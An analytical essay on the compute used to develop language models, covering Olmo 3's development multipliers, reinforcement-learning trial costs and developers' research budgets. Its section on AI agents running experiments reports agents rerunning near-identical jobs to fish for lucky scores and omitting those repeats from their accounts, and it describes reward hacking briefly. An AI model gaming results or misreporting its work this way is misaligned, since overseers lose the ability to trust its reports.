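The 17-fold difference holds only for the 32B models, although the researchers apply it to reasoning models in general in their abstract. The 7B figures differ by a factor of 1.8. The comparison also leaves out the SFT on reasoning examples, because both versions went through it. That stage used 24,864 kilowatt-hours at 32B. If we add it to each side, Think's post-training used 4 times as much energy as Instruct's. If we also include pretraining and the other shared stages, the final runs behind Think used only 6 per cent more energy than those behind Instruct.

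Because the development figures combine the two versions, we can't tell whether Think's trials also used many times more compute than Instruct's.

### Did the development share rise from 50 per cent?

Morrison and colleagues present the 82 per cent as an increase of roughly 65 per cent over the 50 per cent in an earlier study of the same institute's models. That study, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025), covers 813 development runs and several generations of OLMo models with up to 13 billion parameters.

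The 2025 abstract gives the impact of development as about 50 per cent "of that of training". The 2026 paper gives this earlier result as about 50 per cent of total compute and, elsewhere, as development costs roughly equal to those of the final models. If development is half as large as the final runs, it is a third of the total and the multiplier is 1.5. If it is half of the total, the multiplier is 2.

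The figures in the 2025 study support its abstract. Development used 459 megawatt-hours and the final runs used 913, so development used 50 per cent as much energy as the final runs and 33 per cent of the total. The carbon figures, 159 and 312 tonnes, give almost the same proportions. López-Rauhut and colleagues also interpret the study as attributing two thirds of the project's impact to the final models.

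The share is higher when measured in GPU-hours. Morrison and colleagues reported 680,000 GPU-hours for development in 2025 and 1.65 million in total, a share of 41 per cent. But the total probably omits one of the final models, which was trained on LUMI, a supercomputer outside the institute's own clusters, so the true share is probably somewhat lower. The 970,000 hours not spent on development would have to account for 913 megawatt-hours, or about 940 watts per processor. An H100 draws at most 700 watts, or 840 with the study's highest allowance for cooling and other building losses. Without the 149 megawatt-hours used by the LUMI run, the average is a plausible 790 watts.

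The 2025 researchers also counted six unreleased models, trained for internal experiments, among their final runs. These models used 84 megawatt-hours. Counting that energy as development instead raises development's share of the total from 33 to 40 per cent and the multiplier from 1.5 to 1.7.

The development share therefore rose by more than claimed in the 2026 paper. Measured by energy, it at least doubled, from 33–40 per cent to 81 per cent, and the multiplier rose from 1.5–1.7 to 5.2.

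Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to a pipeline with more stages, each needing its own experiments. Their figures only partly support this explanation. Olmo 3's development share would still have been 79.5 per cent without post-training. Most of the rise therefore happened in pretraining and mid-training, and the 2025 study already included experiments with mid-training recipes and data mixtures.

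Part of the rise may come from the choice of models. The 2025 study covers at least four released 7B models from successive generations, along with models of several other sizes. Olmo 3 is a single generation with one pretraining run at each of two sizes. Releasing more models from a similar amount of experimental compute lowers the development share.

The growth in total emissions also partly reflects a change of method. Including hardware manufacturing, the estimate rose from 493 tonnes in 2025 to 4,251 in 2026. The researchers describe this as a roughly eightfold increase and attribute it to larger models and a more complex pipeline. However, the 2025 study did not include the factor of 1.74 for equipment other than GPUs. Without it, the 2026 total would be about 2,500 tonnes, roughly 5 times the earlier figure.

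### How far the result applies

Olmo 3 comes from one non-profit laboratory. Morrison and colleagues note that their development share agrees with estimates from the accounts of three large AI companies, but very different pipelines could produce similar averages. The multiplier also depends on which models a laboratory releases. The final runs for the 7B models took only about 261,000 GPU-hours. If the institute had run all the same experiments and released only those models, the multiplier would have been 27. This is an extreme case, because some of the trials would have been unnecessary without the 32B model.

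The small final runs in post-training have a similar effect. If a company used ten times as much compute as the institute for its final reinforcement learning runs but ran the same trials, the multiplier for reinforcement learning would fall from 12.3 to 2.1, and the overall multiplier from 5.6 to 3.7. Longer final runs might require longer trials, though, and the Olmo figures can't show how the two grow together.

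The final-run figures for reinforcement learning may also be too low. Ettinger and colleagues describe about 5 days of reinforcement learning for the first 32B Think model, then 21 more on 224 GPUs for the improved version, Olmo 3.1. If the first 5 days used the same number of GPUs, the total is about 140,000 GPU-hours, but the table lists 95,900. The final run for the 7B Think model took about 15 days on nine eight-GPU servers, or about 26,000 GPU-hours, but the table lists 9,760. The table also lists equal hours for this model's generator and trainer, although the team used seven servers for generation and two for training.

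Training that continued after the released checkpoint and time lost to crashes could explain part of these differences. If all the missing hours belonged to the final runs and the researchers had counted them as development, the multiplier for reinforcement learning would be about 8 instead of 12, and the overall multiplier would fall only from 5.6 to 5.4. The gap between the 7B Think and Instruct models would be wider than the published 1.8-fold difference.

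Some of the development compute was not used to make Think and Instruct. The institute also released several 7B models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, so that other researchers could study how pretraining data affects reinforcement learning. These models are not listed among the final runs, so if the 8.34 million GPU-hours include their training, it counts as development even though the models are public. The team also repeated the 7B Think run on improved software and reached similar performance in 6 days instead of 15. Later models can use the faster software too.

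Olmo 3 benefited from earlier experiments that its compute total doesn't include. Its architecture and many of its settings follow Olmo 2. The team chose benchmarks for small trial models using existing Olmo 2 models of various sizes and the scores of 70 models from other developers. López-Rauhut and colleagues argue that the boundary of a project is less clear at laboratories that have built language models before. A laboratory starting from nothing might therefore use a larger share of its compute on development for the same model.

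GPU-hours also give reinforcement learning much more weight than FLOP would. The trainer for the 32B Think model processed 18.7 billion tokens. At 8 FLOP per parameter for generating each token and training on it, the run took about 4.8×10^21 FLOP, or 0.5 per cent of the 1.06×10^24 FLOP for pretraining. In GPU-hours, the same run equals 9 per cent of pretraining. Including rollouts that the team generated but did not train on would raise the FLOP figure somewhat. Even so, average utilisation was only about 1.4 per cent. In a separate speed test, Ettinger and colleagues measured utilisation of about 1 per cent for generation.

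Post-training would be a very small part of a total measured in FLOP, so the overall multiplier would be close to the base model's. That multiplier would be 4.9 if the base model's trials achieved the same utilisation as its final runs, and 2.9 if they achieved half that utilisation. Nobody has published the trials' utilisation. Their power draw is a poor substitute, because the rollout generators drew nearly as much power as processors in pretraining while performing a small fraction of the arithmetic.

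### What the researchers recommend

Morrison and colleagues ask developers to report at least a development multiplier, and also the resources used at every stage, including post-training and data generation. They also want developers to disclose how much extra energy and water their data centres use, how they cool them and where the electricity comes from. They ask chip manufacturers to publish the environmental impact of making GPUs, for which only rough estimates exist. They argue that their own accounting of a complex pipeline shows such reporting is practical.

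Developers who publish a multiplier should define it, state the compute of the final runs and the total, and name the unit. The 2025 result caused confusion because "50 per cent" can mean half of the final runs' compute or half of the total. A breakdown by stage would be even more useful, because someone who knew only the figure of 5.6 might apply it to reinforcement learning and estimate less than half of the compute that the institute used for it.

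The number and size of the trials would help too. In 2025, Morrison and colleagues reported the number of development runs and their compute for each group of models, including 375 runs at 7B and 156 at 13B. The 2026 breakdown doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't tell whether the 1.30 million GPU-hours of reinforcement learning trials came from a few long runs or many short ones.

A broader proposal comes from Fernandez, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, who want researchers to use life cycle assessment. This established method from industry adds up a product's impacts from the extraction of raw materials to disposal. It isn't independent support for the recommendations, because Emma Strubell is an author of both 2026 papers and several of the same researchers worked on the 2025 study. But it offers a way to connect development compute with a model's later use. Their formula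 for the cost of answering a batch of requests is, in words,

cost per batch = cost of running the model + share of hardware manufacturing + (experiments + training) / number of batches over the model's lifetime.

Suppose the Olmo 3 models answered 10 billion batches in total. The final runs would add 0.19 watt-hours to each batch, and the final runs and development together would add 1.03 watt-hours. Both amounts shrink as people use the models more, but the second stays about 5 times the first.

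Researchers doing the assessment must also state which processes they include and what product or service they are measuring. Fernandez and colleagues suggest that a developer could choose a set of trained models as the product. This would suit Olmo 3, whose development figures cover the whole model family.

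## Why does reinforcement learning take so many trial runs?

The Allen Institute used about 11 GPU-hours on trials for every GPU-hour in Olmo 3's final reinforcement learning runs. Reinforcement learning has many settings that affect one another, and developers can't yet calculate good values in advance. A bad setting may also do no visible harm for thousands of GPU-hours. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied both problems in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 processors, which are faster than the H100, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems.

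### Settings that need testing

The loss function determines how much each token of a rollout changes the model. Many loss functions use the ratio

ρ = token's probability in the trainer / token's probability in the generator.

The two probabilities differ because the trainer has often updated the model since the generator wrote the token. If a token's probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.25, ρ is 1.25. GRPO, the method DeepSeek used for R1, stops reinforcing a token from a good answer once ρ passes a limit. Khatri and colleagues set this limit at 1.2, so the example token would have no effect. They set it at 1.26 for DAPO, a variant of GRPO, so the token would count. Changing DAPO's limit changed the highest pass rate the model seemed able to reach. CISPO, which caps each token's weight but never discards one, gave similar results with caps of 4, 5 and 8.

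Developers also have to decide how far the generator may lag behind the trainer. If no lag is allowed, processors sit idle, but if the lag is too long, the model learns from answers written by an outdated version of itself. One common method is to generate a large batch of answers and then use it for several updates. In another, PipelineRL, the trainer sends its new parameters to the generator after every update, even in the middle of an answer, and pauses if it gets too many steps ahead. Khatri and colleagues found that PipelineRL reached about the same pass rate with less compute, and they chose a maximum lead of eight steps.

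Prompts need to be neither too easy nor too hard for the current model. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, the chance that 16 rollouts all get the same score is p^16 + (1 − p)^16. This almost never happens at a pass rate of 50 per cent, but at 95 per cent it happens 44 per cent of the time, and those rollouts are wasted. Prompts also become easier as the model improves, so a set that works at the start of a run can waste compute later. In the ScaleRL recipe, which combined the best settings from the study, the developers permanently dropped any prompt once the model's pass rate on it reached 90 per cent.

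Khatri and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They also tried a penalty for long correct answers, which started at 12,000 tokens and rose to 1 at 14,000, where it cancelled the reward. In runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, the penalty worked no better than interrupting the model and making it give its final answer.

Settings that suit one model may not suit another. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions. A developer who switches to a new base model may therefore have to repeat earlier trials.

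### Why failures can appear late

In the ScaleRL study, unstable runs often had a growing number of unfinished answers. As training makes answers longer, more of them reach the length limit. The software cuts these off and leaves them out of the update, so the model learns from a smaller batch. With 768 answers per batch, runs usually became unstable when 10 to 15 per cent of answers were cut off, and performance didn't recover without intervention.

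The starting recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours. Adjusting DAPO's limit delayed the instability to about 5,000 GPU-hours, greater numerical precision to about 6,000, and CISPO to about 7,000. A trial of 4,000 GPU-hours would therefore have been long enough to reveal the instability in the starting recipe, but too short to reveal it in any of the three improved versions.

Some runs collapsed for reasons Khatri and colleagues couldn't explain. GSPO, a loss function that calculates ρ for whole answers, sometimes caused a sudden drop in performance partway through a run. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked for the 8-billion-parameter model but failed repeatedly for Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters. The researchers looked for a software bug and didn't find one.

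Numerical mismatch is harder to notice because the run continues to improve. The generator and trainer use different software, which computes slightly different token probabilities from identical parameters, so the ratio ρ differs from 1 even before the first update. Calculating the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs reduces the difference. In an early version of the recipe, this raised the estimated highest pass rate from 52 to 61 per cent. A developer who had not tried this fix would have seen a smooth curve that levelled off too soon, and might have blamed the model or the data.

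A run can also stop improving on some tests but not others. With small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stalled early while the pass rate on held-out problems from the training set kept rising. Cheng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning often made a model more likely to solve a mathematics problem on the first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in 1,024 attempts. Developers who measure only average accuracy would not see that loss.

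Reward hacking, which DeepSeek encountered with R1's reward models, may not be visible in average reward, the usual measure of progress. For example, a model might learn to produce the right outputs for a fixed set of code tests without writing a program that works in general. Its average reward rises either way, so researchers need a separate test to detect the problem.

### The size of the ScaleRL experiments

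Khatri and colleagues ran their study in three stages. They first changed one part of a starting recipe at a time, in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours, and trained stable variants for longer. They then combined the best choices into ScaleRL and reversed seven choices one at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours per run. Finally, they tested longer answers, larger batches, a larger model and a mixture of mathematics and code, in runs of 30,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. On the 80 GPUs they typically used, a first-stage run took about two days and a 16,000-GPU-hour run took more than eight.

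There were too many possible combinations to test them all. The first stage covered seven design choices, three with three main options and four with two. Testing every combination would have taken 3^3 × 2^4 = 432 runs, or about 1.7 million GPU-hours at 4,000 GPU-hours per run. Changing one choice at a time takes only 11 runs, including the starting recipe, or 44,000 GPU-hours.

But testing one change at a time can be misleading when choices affect one another. Greater numerical precision helped the early recipe a lot, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model after the other improvements were added, and helped again with Llama 4 Scout. The second stage was meant to catch such interactions. Its seven runs took 112,000 GPU-hours, more than the study's largest single run. All seven reached ceilings close to ScaleRL's, so most of this compute went into finding differences in how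 quickly each version learned.

Even repeating the same recipe gives different results. Khatri and colleagues ran ScaleRL three times for 16,000 GPU-hours each, and the estimated ceilings varied by up to 1.5 percentage points either way. They therefore treated differences under 2 points as too small to interpret.

### Predicting a long run

To avoid running every recipe to its limit, Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the early part of each run:

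R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, R₀ is the pass rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the run approaches. The run has made half of its possible gain after C_mid GPU-hours, since the denominator equals 2 when C = C_mid. B controls how steeply the curve rises around that point.

Every 100 training steps, the researchers measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems they had kept out of training, with 16 answers to each. They usually ignored the first 1,500 GPU-hours, when the pass rate rose quickly and didn't follow the curve. For the largest run, they fitted the curve up to 50,000 GPU-hours and obtained C_mid = 10,909, B = 1.70 and A = 64.5 per cent. If the starting pass rate was 30 per cent, the prediction for 100,000 GPU-hours is

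(10,909 / 100,000)^1.70 = 0.023

R = 30 + 34.5 / 1.023 = 63.7 per cent.

A starting pass rate of 20 per cent would change the prediction only to 63.5. The real run followed the fitted curve closely. An ordinary power law, the usual choice for pretraining, did much worse on the same data and predicted a ceiling of 100 per cent.

This was an easier test than doubling the compute might suggest. On the fitted curve, the pass rate was already 62.1 per cent at 50,000 GPU-hours, so the second half of the run added only 1.6 points, less than the 2-point margin of error for the ceiling. A recipe that gained the same amount with every doubling would have reached about 66.4 per cent, so the test could still show whether improvement was levelling off or continuing. For Llama 4 Scout, the researchers fitted the curve up to 16,000 GPU-hours, and the prediction held up to 45,000.

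The fitted curves also show how a short trial can lead a developer to choose the wrong recipe. This table compares two batch sizes for ScaleRL, again assuming a starting pass rate of 30 per cent.

| Answers per batch | C_mid, GPU-hours | B | Ceiling | Pass rate at 4,000 GPU-hours | At 16,000 | At 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2,542 | 1.92 | 61.0% | 51.8% | 60.1% | 61.0% |
| 2,048 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 64.5% | 35.3% | 52.7% | 63.7% |

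The larger batch overtakes the smaller one only at about 38,000 GPU-hours, so a developer who compared scores at 4,000 or 16,000 would reject the larger one. Similarly, raising the limit on answer length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens increased the ceiling from 61.0 to 64.5 per cent, but the run took more than four times as long to reach its midpoint.

### Later tests of the curve

Several later studies found the ceiling difficult to estimate from short runs, and the formula explains why. When C is much smaller than C_mid, the curve is approximately

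R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) × (C/C_mid)^B.

With B = 1.7, doubling the possible gain and making C_mid 1.5 times as large leaves this expression almost unchanged. Early data therefore can't show whether a recipe has a high ceiling and a late midpoint or a low ceiling and an early midpoint.

The runs in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) were too short to determine the score's ceiling, and extending every run would have taken much more compute. The paper instead used a log-linear formula, in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the score. The formula approximates a short section of the S-shaped curve but can't predict where improvement will stop.

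Cheng and colleagues compared the two formulas by fitting both to the first 200 steps of training and extending them to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. The log-linear formula predicted better for a model trained only on mathematics. The S-shaped curve predicted better for a model trained on mathematics and code, because its scores began to level off. Both formulas predicted mathematics scores and overall averages well but were less reliable for coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues had fitted their curves to problems similar to those in training, and Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that such predictions may not extend to other abilities a developer wants to improve.

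The curve has also worked outside ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) uses it for a system that creates its own practice problems, measuring compute by the number of generated answers. Removing up to 30 per cent of the final data, or half of all data points at random, changed the estimated ceiling by only 1.1 per cent. A stable estimate can still be wrong, and the paper notes that nobody can observe the true ceiling.

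None of these formulas describes a run that collapses. For such runs, *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) records the best score before the collapse instead of a fitted ceiling. That is reasonable for comparing finished runs, but a developer can't use it to predict that a promising trial will fail later.

### Could prediction reduce development compute?

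The possible saving depends mainly on how early developers can stop their trials. With ten candidate recipes and a planned final run of 100,000 GPU-hours, running all ten to the end takes 1 million GPU-hours, and development accounts for 90 per cent of that. If the developers stop every run at 50,000 GPU-hours and continue only the best, the total falls to 550,000 and the development share to 82 per cent. If 8,000 GPU-hours are enough to choose, the total is 172,000 and the share is 42 per cent. Khatri and colleagues used 8,000 GPU-hours for their 16,000-hour runs, but their run with the larger batch had not reached its midpoint by then.

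Published results could save more compute. Another company can start from the ScaleRL recipe without repeating the 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments behind it, though it would still need to test the recipe on its own model and tasks. Khatri and colleagues left reinforcement learning with tools or several rounds of interaction to future work. A pipeline with separate specialists for mathematics, coding and search may need a separate set of trials for each.

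Developers may also use the compute they save for other experiments. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the processors allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent the following week. Work on other models made up for about 85 per cent of the decline. Better prediction might similarly let a company test more ideas with the same processors, in which case the development share would not fall.

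### Experiments run by AI agents

AI agents can now write training code, start runs and choose the next experiment without waiting for a person. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two coding agents that made about 10,000 runs in two weeks, using about 14,000 H200-hours. The agents tried to train a very small language model to a set level of accuracy in as few steps as possible. The better agent reached it in 2,930 steps, compared with a human baseline of 2,990.

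More careful agents may need more runs for each idea. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models worked on a similar task in 153 sessions. Each session used eight H200 processors for up to eight days, or about 1,500 GPU-hours. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe with eight different random seeds. The strongest models repeated borderline experiments and retried ideas that had failed under earlier recipes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 closed 82 per cent of the gap between the starting recipe and the human record, but no model found a fundamentally new method.

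Those experiments concerned pretraining. Owen and Bye (2026) tested post-training for Epoch AI in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*. They gave Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, without internet access, and asked them to invent a technique that improved on a strong existing method. They compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human technique that neither model had seen. After allowing for slower training and excluding improvements outside the task, they found that GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

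Both agents repeated nearly identical runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Repeating a run can show how much its results vary, but these agents kept the lucky results and barely mentioned the repeats, or omitted them. Their experiments used compute without showing that the methods worked. Newer models that had probably seen the human technique in their training data also failed to match it, so carrying out a known idea remained difficult.

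Larger tests are in preparation. OpenRSI, a project to measure how well agents can improve model development, lists a reinforcement learning task that needs 20,864 H100-hours per run, about seven times the allowance in Epoch AI's test. More time and compute won't necessarily solve the problem. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute to work on questions from two unpublished papers. They completed the engineering but made little progress on the questions.

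Each of these experiments uses compute both to train the trial model and to run the agent as it reads code and logs, considers the results and writes the next program. A log of training jobs omits the agent's compute because the agent runs on separate inference servers, which may belong to another company. A total for final runs omits the compute for both the experiment and the agent. Even a development total like Olmo 3's would omit agents running on other machines.

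This use is already substantial at OpenAI. By mid-August 2026, the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 of agent tokens per day, at the prices outside customers pay. A researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. OpenAI reports that its agents worked the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August, though the company's available compute had grown too.

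In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Emberson estimates how fast the spending is growing. Monthly doubling can't last long, because it would mean a 4,096-fold increase in a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that computing capacity for running agents grows 4.6-fold a year.

Customer prices are higher than the cost of the compute, so these figures don't convert directly into GPU-hours. As a rough illustration, 100 researchers each using $600 of tokens a day for 250 working days would use $15 million worth. If a third of that paid for compute at $2 per GPU-hour, their agents would use 2.5 million GPU-hours, nearly twice as many as all of Olmo 3's reinforcement learning trials.

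Agents also complicate the European Commission's exemption for experiments that helped a model only through lessons learnt by humans. If an agent runs a trial, interprets the result and changes the recipe itself, it may be that no person learnt the lesson. The exemption doesn't make clear whether a developer should then count the trial, the agent's tokens or both.

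## What do other developers' figures and accounts show?

Few developers have broken down their trials by stage, as the Allen Institute did for Olmo 3. Most publish a figure for one or a few final runs, which leaves out the trials. Some companies have also disclosed their total spending on computing for research, which includes the trials and much else.

### Figures for single models

DeepSeek's $5.576 million training cost for V3 is 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, long-context extension 119,000 and post-training 5,000, or 0.2 per cent of the total. DeepSeek stated that the figure left out earlier research and ablations, but it was widely repeated in early 2025 without that statement, and many people compared it with other companies' entire budgets.

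V3 learned partly from an R1-series model. The 5,000 GPU-hours counted for V3's post-training are too few to include that model's reinforcement learning if it took anything like the 101,000 GPU-hours that R1-Zero's did.

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, published a cost for reinforcement learning alone in its 2025 technical report on the reasoning model M1. The full run took three weeks on 512 H800s and cost about $534,700 in GPU rental. That comes to about 258,000 GPU-hours at $2.07 each, well above the 147,000 that DeepSeek reported for R1, R1-Zero and their data. The cost excludes the earlier stages, in which MiniMax continued the pretraining of an existing model on 7.5 trillion tokens and put it through SFT. It also excludes the compute used to test the loss function, CISPO, on a separate Qwen model. ScaleRL later adopted CISPO.

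The best-known training cost for Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the $4.6 million that CNBC reported in November 2025, citing an unnamed source. When Reddit users asked about the number, Moonshot's staff replied that it was not official and that the cost was hard to quantify because research and experiments made up a major part of it. Moonshot did not offer another figure or explain which stages the $4.6 million might cover.

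Hugging Face, a company that hosts and develops open models, published the compute used for its trials of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. The main pretraining run took 276,480 GPU-hours on H100s. Pretraining ablations took 69,120 GPU-hours, mid-training ablations took 46,080, and a restart and the related debugging took another 46,080. The team had restarted the run from the beginning after finding a fault about a trillion tokens in. Development therefore took 161,280 GPU-hours, or 37 per cent of the total, and the total was 1.6 times the compute of the main run.

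That is far below the multiplier of 4.9 for Olmo 3's base models, and the length of the final run probably explains part of the gap. Hugging Face trained SmolLM3 on about 11 trillion tokens, or about 3,700 per parameter, compared with 172 for the larger Olmo 3 model. A small model with a very long final run will have a low multiplier even after a thorough search. The SmolLM3 figures also stop at mid-training, so they don't show how many trials its post-training needed.

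Some 2026 reports, such as *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, itemise post-training but not the trials behind it.

| Model | Published figure | Final stages covered | Trials covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | $5.576 million | All, from pretraining on | None |
| MiniMax-M1 | $534,700 | Reinforcement learning | None |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | $4.6 million, unofficial | Unknown | Unknown |
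| SmolLM3 | 437,760 GPU-hours | Pretraining | Pretraining and mid-training |

### From research budgets to final runs

Denain and Wu estimated how much of three companies' spending on computing for research and development (R&D) paid for the final runs of released models. Their estimates were 9.6 per cent for OpenAI, 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI.

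The figures for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai come from documents they had to publish when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute from the last quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million from mid-2024 to mid-2025.

The evidence for OpenAI's budget is less direct. Epoch AI assembled the budget from press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors in September 2024, so the last quarter of that year was a projection. The reports gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. The research figure was an annual charge for spending that OpenAI spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion of actual research spending in 2024 and $5 billion in total. With three years, the total would be $6 billion and the final runs' share would be 8 per cent.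 If OpenAI spent only $1 billion on research, the share would be 12 per cent.

Epoch AI added OpenAI's training and research spending together because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates them. Even without the research spending, the final runs, at about $480 million, would be only 16 per cent of the $3 billion labelled as training.

Part of one year's budget pays for models released the next year. Denain and Wu therefore assume a one-quarter lag and compare OpenAI's spending in 2024 with its releases from April 2024 to March 2025. The true delay may well be longer, which would affect the result because budgets grow quickly. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, moving the spending window back by another quarter would shrink the budget by about 14 per cent and raise the final runs' share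 of it from 9.6 to 11 per cent.

Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs by converting each model's FLOP, taken from Epoch AI's database, to GPU-hours and then to dollars. A run of 10^24 FLOP on H800s at 25 per cent utilisation takes 1.12 million GPU-hours, which cost $2.2 million at $2 an hour. The inputs are uncertain. The same run costs $1.2 million at 35 per cent utilisation and $1.50 an hour, and $5.6 million at 15 per cent and $3.

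Denain and Wu handled this uncertainty with a Monte Carlo simulation. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times, drawing random values from plausible ranges for utilisation, price and, where a developer had not disclosed enough, the FLOP themselves. In each draw they applied the same price and utilisation to all the models, reasoning that both depend mostly on market conditions and the period. This makes the total more uncertain, because a price that is too high for one model is probably too high for the others, so the errors don't cancel. If four models of equal cost had independent errors, the errors would partly cancel and the relative uncertainty of the total would be half that of each model.

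### How firm are the shares?

The next table converts the shares into dollars. The last column shows what share of the FLOP went to the final runs, assuming for illustration that all the other work ran at half the final runs' utilisation.

| Company | R&D compute | Final runs, share of cost | Final runs, cost | Other R&D per $1 of final runs | Final runs, share of FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
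| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $9.40 | 18% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $3.40 | 37% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $7.10 | 22% |

Final runs account for a smaller share of the total in dollars than they would in FLOP, because waiting, debugging and failed jobs reduce utilisation in experiments. Under the table's assumption, OpenAI's total would be 5.7 times the final runs in FLOP, compared with 10.4 times in dollars.

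The budget and the cost of the final run in this fraction also come from different kinds of evidence. The budget is the amount billed, so it includes every hour the company paid for. The cost of a final run is usually calculated from its FLOP, so time lost to crashes, repeated work or idle processors is counted as "other R&D" unless the assumed utilisation allows for it. For the larger Olmo 3 model, an estimate based on full training speed would have moved a quarter of the real cost of pretraining into "other R&D".

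Besides development compute for the released models, the remainder includes basic research, synthetic data (some of which the released models trained on) and work on future models. Suppose a company spends $100 million on final runs, $100 million on the trials behind them and $200 million on trials for next year's larger models. Final runs make up 25 per cent of its budget but half the cost of its current models. The faster a company grows, the more its spending on future models lowers the share that goes to final runs. Morrison and colleagues point out that Olmo 3's 82 per cent is close to the companies' figures, but they are comparing GPU-hours for one family of models with dollars for everything a company's researchers did.

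MiniMax's result depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video-generation model. Denain and Wu estimate that its final run cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They consider this reasonable because the Hailuo products brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025. Without the Hailuo models, the final runs' share falls to 12.2 per cent. If we hold the cost of the non-Hailuo final runs at about $17 million and vary only the cost of Hailuo 02, the share ranges from 16 per cent at the low estimate to 48 per cent at the high one.

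Denain and Wu note that removing Hailuo only from the final runs makes their share of the budget too low, because the budget still includes the research behind Hailuo. If that research took a third of the budget, in line with Hailuo's share of revenue, the other models' final runs would account for about 18 per cent of the remainder.

MiniMax's budget is uncertain too. In a separate breakdown of company costs, Epoch AI lists $142 million of R&D compute for the first three quarters of 2025, citing MiniMax's prospectus. Denain and Wu give almost the same amount, but for a period one quarter longer. If the shorter period is right and spending in the missing quarter matched the average of the other three, the budget for the longer period was about $189 million and the final runs' share about 17 per cent.

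A similar comparison for Z.ai gives $183 million for the first half of 2025, which leaves only $33 million of its $216 million total for the half-year before. Either the two figures use different definitions or Z.ai's spending rose more than fivefold from one half-year to the next. If spending rose that fast, the choice of a one-quarter lag would greatly affect the final runs' share. The $216 million also covers only fees paid to outside computing services. Z.ai owns some hardware too, so its full budget was higher and the final runs' share of it was lower.

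The estimated share of OpenAI's budget that went to final runs depends mostly on the cost of GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that cost from the hardware rather than the FLOP, assuming 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Using the geometric mean of each range gives about $390 million, or four fifths of the $480 million for all the final runs. At the top of all three ranges, GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.19 billion, and final runs would have taken roughly a quarter of the budget.

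The exact percentages are unreliable, but the finding that final runs took a minority of spending would probably hold even if the estimates were far off. OpenAI's final runs would have had to cost more than five times the estimate to reach half of its budget, and Z.ai's about four times. Within the stated ranges, only MiniMax's share comes close to half, and that would require Hailuo 02 to have been extremely expensive.

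### Why post-training can't be separated

The study cannot show how much of the money went into post-training, because Denain and Wu define a final run as pretraining and post-training together, and the companies' R&D figures don't divide trials by stage. For Olmo 3, trials of the base models took 76 per cent of all development compute and reinforcement learning trials took 19 per cent. A company that concentrated on reasoning could have the reverse proportions and report the same total.

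Even the compute figures for the final post-training runs of OpenAI's reasoning models are assumptions. Epoch AI put the compute of the o-series, which includes o1 and the first version of o3, at between 1 and 30 per cent of the compute of the underlying base models, which it presumed were GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The GPT-4o estimate itself ranges from 10^25 to 5×10^25 FLOP. These estimates can support a total in which GPT-4.5 dominates, but they are too loose to show how much compute reinforcement learning used.

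For the Chinese companies, the difficulty is that Denain and Wu give two different utilisation ranges for reinforcement learning, 5 to 20 per cent in the main text and 1 to 10 per cent in the appendix. The simulation uses log-normal distributions, in which the median is the geometric mean of the 10th and 90th percentiles, so the median utilisation is 10 per cent with the first range and 3.2 per cent with the second. The same reinforcement learning run therefore costs about three times as much with the second range.

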